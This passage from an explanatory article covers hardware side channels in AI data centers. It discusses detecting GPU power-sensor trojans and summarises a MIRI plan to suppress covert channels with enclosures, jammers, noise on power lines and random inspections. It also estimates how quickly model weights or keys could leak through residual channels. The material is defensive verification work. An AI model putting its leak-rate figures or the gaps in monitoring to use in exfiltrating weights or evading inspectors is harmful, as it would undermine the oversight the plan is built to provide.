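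A steady error does little harm because the line absorbs it, but a changing error is harder to remove. If the GPU's sensor drifts by 0.5% as the card warms up, d moves by 3.5 watts at 700 watts. A current-only probe has a similar problem, because a 1% drop in supply voltage raises the current by 1% at the same power. If the expected scatter is uncertain by 5% in either direction, a variance test will miss signals below about 2.2 watts, however long it runs.

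The meter's own noise also affects how long it takes to find a signal. Rahman and Tajdari's smart plug had a typical scatter of 38 watts. At one reading a second, it would take about 16 minutes to find a slow 20-watt wave and almost five years to find a 1-watt wave.

Like any correction for a fixed offset, the correction line would also remove a constant 20-watt discrepancy that a trojan had created by hiding power use since installation. A more accurate external meter would measure the true power, but it couldn't show whether a trojan or an imprecise resistor caused the error in the GPU's reading.

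### Suppressing the channel

Another strategy is to make hidden signals too weak to carry much data, whether or not anyone detects them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, sets out such a plan in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The plan assumes an international agreement under which inspectors monitor a data center whose owner may cheat.

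The plan relies on the Shannon–Hartley formula for the greatest rate at which a channel can carry data:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The inspectors can reduce S with shielding and increase N by adding noise. To limit a 1-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit per second, they have to keep the signal power below about 0.7 millionths of the noise power.

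In MIRI's example, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds each group of eight racks. A jammer inside emits radio noise, and a nearby antenna is used to check for unexpected signals. Because the inspectors generate the noise, they can subtract it from the antenna's reading or pause it at moments the owner can't predict. Cooling water falls through air inside a tank, which breaks the path for sound. Equipment at the boundary converts light from the optical fibers to electricity and back, so light from the owner's hardware never leaves.

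Signals on power cables are harder to block because commercial filters remove high frequencies but typically let kilohertz signals through. MIRI calculates that a 10-kilohertz band with a signal 100 times stronger than the noise could carry about 67 kilobits per second on one cable, or 4.3 megabits per second on the 64 cables of an eight-rack group. It proposes adding noise to each cable to reduce the rate to tens of bits per second.

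Inspectors would also open or dismantle a random sample of machines. If a fraction p of the machines hides something and inspectors always recognize it, the chance of finding at least one among n machines is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten machines, the chance is 65% if a tenth of them are altered, but under 10% if one in a hundred is.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of eight $4 million racks. That excludes guards and inspections. Destroying ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars each time. The estimate comes from a three-week study that did not build a prototype, and the price of the power filters is especially uncertain.

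MIRI's plan tolerates leaks of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes about three and a half years to leak, but a 256-bit key takes a twentieth of a second. If 100 groups each leaked a different part of the model, the total time would fall to 13 days. The plan also leaves out heat and low-frequency magnetic fields because they carry data slowly. MIRI cites a magnetic channel that carried 40 bits per second through a shielding cage, enough to send the same key in about six seconds.

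The plan also assumes an adversary who loses everything if caught once. That may describe a government bound by a treaty, but an anonymous attacker who planted a trojan at a foundry risks less. An operator defending its own site has an advantage over MIRI's inspectors because it already controls the building, but it would still have to monitor the ordinary network link, which no enclosure can block.

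### After an alarm

The operator should save the logs at full resolution before anyone restarts the machine or changes its settings, because a restart could stop a trojan that a particular event had triggered. If the suspect GPU handles keys or weights, the operator can also tighten the egress rules and replace the keys while the investigation continues.

Most alarms will have ordinary causes. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, examined 69 recorded GPU incidents at a German computing center over about 13 months. They studied in detail five incidents in which a server lost contact with its GPUs. Some or all GPU readings disappeared, usually without a clear warning in the earlier values. Three of the five happened on the same server. Missing readings are therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a recurring problem on one machine may just be a fault.

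The operator should check error logs, power limits, clock speeds, temperatures and any power-smoothing software. A GPU that slowed down when the alarm went off, or that was waiting for a straggler, probably needs no further investigation.

If the alarm remains unexplained, the operator can physically swap the suspect board with one from another server and run the same job on both boards. Unlike moving the job to another GPU, this also tests whether the server is the cause. The replacement board should come from a different production batch, because if every board in the batch carries the trojan, the pattern will appear to follow the job.

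| Where the pattern appears after the swap | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| On the suspect board with any job | Faulty sensor, unusual settings or a trojan |
| With the job on any board | Wrong baseline, the job's software or a trojan in every board tested |
| In the original server with any board | Power supply, cooling or the server's own hardware |
| Only with this job on this board | A fault that appears under that load, or a trojan that the job triggers |
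| Nowhere | Chance, a fault that has cleared or a trojan that has stopped |

Swapping boards once can mislead if the pattern comes and goes. The operator could toss a coin each hour for ten hours to decide which of two boards runs the job. If the pattern has nothing to do with the board, the chance that it appears in exactly the hours when the suspect board runs the job is 1 in 1,024.

The next step is to attach an outside meter while the board is still in its server, because moving it to a bench could remove whatever triggers the trojan. If the meter shows the pattern and the GPU's own reading doesn't, the operator should check whether the two sensors' speeds and averaging windows account for the difference. If they don't, the GPU's reading is wrong in a way that a steady calibration error can't explain.

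If the evidence still points to the board, the operator should keep it and record who handles it. Sending it back under warranty could destroy the evidence or return the board to the party responsible. Electron-microscope imaging damages the chip, unlike X-rays, so examiners need a spare board from the same batch.
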